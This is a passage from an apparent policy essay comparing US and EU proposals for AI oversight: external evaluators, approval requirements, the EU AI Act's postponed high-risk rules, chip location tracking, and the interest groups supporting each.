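| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | If it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Some overridden | Anthropic |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the most access. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, which matters if the most dangerous models are never released. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take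 18 months to start. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican sponsor, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" and leaves states room for their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

AI companies' own proposals suggest where they would resist monitoring. Anthropic's draft and a federal plan published by OpenAI both rely on private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's plan, argues that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer's payments could not depend on the results of an evaluation. This would prevent a developer from paying for a pass, but not from dropping an evaluator that had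 been too strict. Makers of electronic truck logs had the same incentive to please the firms they monitored.

AI safety advocates sharply criticised Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them since June. Within days, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

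The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has not waited for Congress and has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement effectively formalises the administration's current approach.

### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union passed its AI Act before the main retreat began. The Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or welfare decisions, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026.

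In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act, and some governments also wanted a delay. The European Commission proposed one that November, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Digital rights groups objected that the wider package weakened people's protections. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start of the Act's rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

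The companies had a fair point, because a firm cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay also postpones safeguards for people assessed by these systems, including welfare applicants. The EU could have introduced simpler duties, such as record-keeping, on time and delayed only those that depended on the missing standards.

### The objections and the replies to them

The cost of delay is a stronger objection than the cost of paperwork. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the Great American AI Act, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a month's wait for approval would cost the developer roughly $4 million. Evaluators who already work inside the company could shorten the wait by starting tests during development. A regulator with too few staff would either lengthen the wait or approve models it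 had barely examined.

AI developers' trade secrets are harder to protect than those of most inspected firms, because a rival may be able to copy a training method from a short description. That risk is a better reason to control what evaluators can take away and whom they can work for next than to keep them out. US federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Such laws do not prevent every leak, and an IRS contractor was able to steal rich Americans' tax records.

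The security objection to chip tracking is that any added mechanism gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Nvidia's chips can already prove their configuration to a remote computer, so a location check would extend an existing feature through a software update. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Answering a timing signal is also very different from obeying a shutdown command. But Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Customers therefore have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control, even if the current bill doesn't allow it.

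Chipmakers also warn that foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips seem to send information to Washington. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes this argument, and the Chinese regulator's questions show that such suspicion can reduce Nvidia's sales. But six companies that track sensitive shipments told Congress that they expect verification to speed up export approvals and increase sales, NBC News reported. These companies could also profit from a tracking requirement. Neither side has good evidence on how buyers would react. Any comparison of the two positions should also include the advantage that smuggled chips give Chinese developers. The corresponding argument about AI models is that waiting for approval lets Chinese developers catch up. This applies most to long reviews and very little to an inspector who reads incident logs.

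Small companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had good reason to object to the shutdown duty in early versions of SB 1047. A developer cannot shut down copies that run on other people's computers, and Wiener amended the bill to limit the duty to models the developer controls. Revenue thresholds now exempt most small firms, but they can also wrongly exempt a start-up that has billions from investors and no revenue because it has no product to sell. A threshold based on spending on computing would cover such a firm.

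Monitoring chips raises less of a privacy concern than bank reporting did. A location check reveals which data centre holds a chip, and the draft that CSIS reviewed left out consumer hardware. Few voters own the chips it covers, so opponents also lack the allies who defeated bank reporting. Inspecting AI companies raises a more serious privacy concern, since the logs may contain customers' conversations. Rules could limit inspectors to redacted logs unless they document a reason to see the originals.

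Some people fear that a government able to block AI models could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one that supports it. Narrow legal grounds, like those in Anthropic's draft, limit such abuse but may leave officials unable to act on a serious danger that is not imminent. Requiring written reasons, a short time limit and quick court review would control abuse without such narrow grounds. Safety advocates worry more that the regulator will be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that an approval requirement works only as well as the agency's staffing allows.

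### Who organises for oversight

The benefits of AI oversight are spread across many people, so it needs the kind of skilled advocates that Wilson described. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), AI safety groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. The signatories cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents. The SAFE AI Act, as drafted, meets all three demands.

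National security groups campaign for chip tracking. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of Congress to support the Chip Security Act the day before the committee's vote. These groups mainly want to keep chips from China's military, while many AI safety groups also want governments to be able to monitor dangerous AI development. Both kinds of group can support the same location check for now, but they may disagree about whether to track chips in American data centres.

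Some companies support monitoring because it suits their business, as large trucking firms did with electronic logs. A leading AI developer that already employs safety researchers and publishes risk reports would spend less to comply with a duty to do both than a new competitor would. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, praised an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act for relying on a competitive market of verifiers, according to Capitol Releases. Nvidia has put its new location requirement on foreign cloud providers, which must do much of the work of proving that its export controls are effective.

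Self-interest only partly explains Anthropic's position, and it does not make a rule bad. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, and revenue thresholds exempt its smallest competitors. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have protected every large developer from some state laws and from broader powers to block models. A company can support a moderate rule because it thinks the rule is right, because rivals will find it harder to follow, or because it may prevent a stricter one. The details of a rule, especially who pays the evaluators and whether state laws remain in force, usually reveal more than a company's endorsement.
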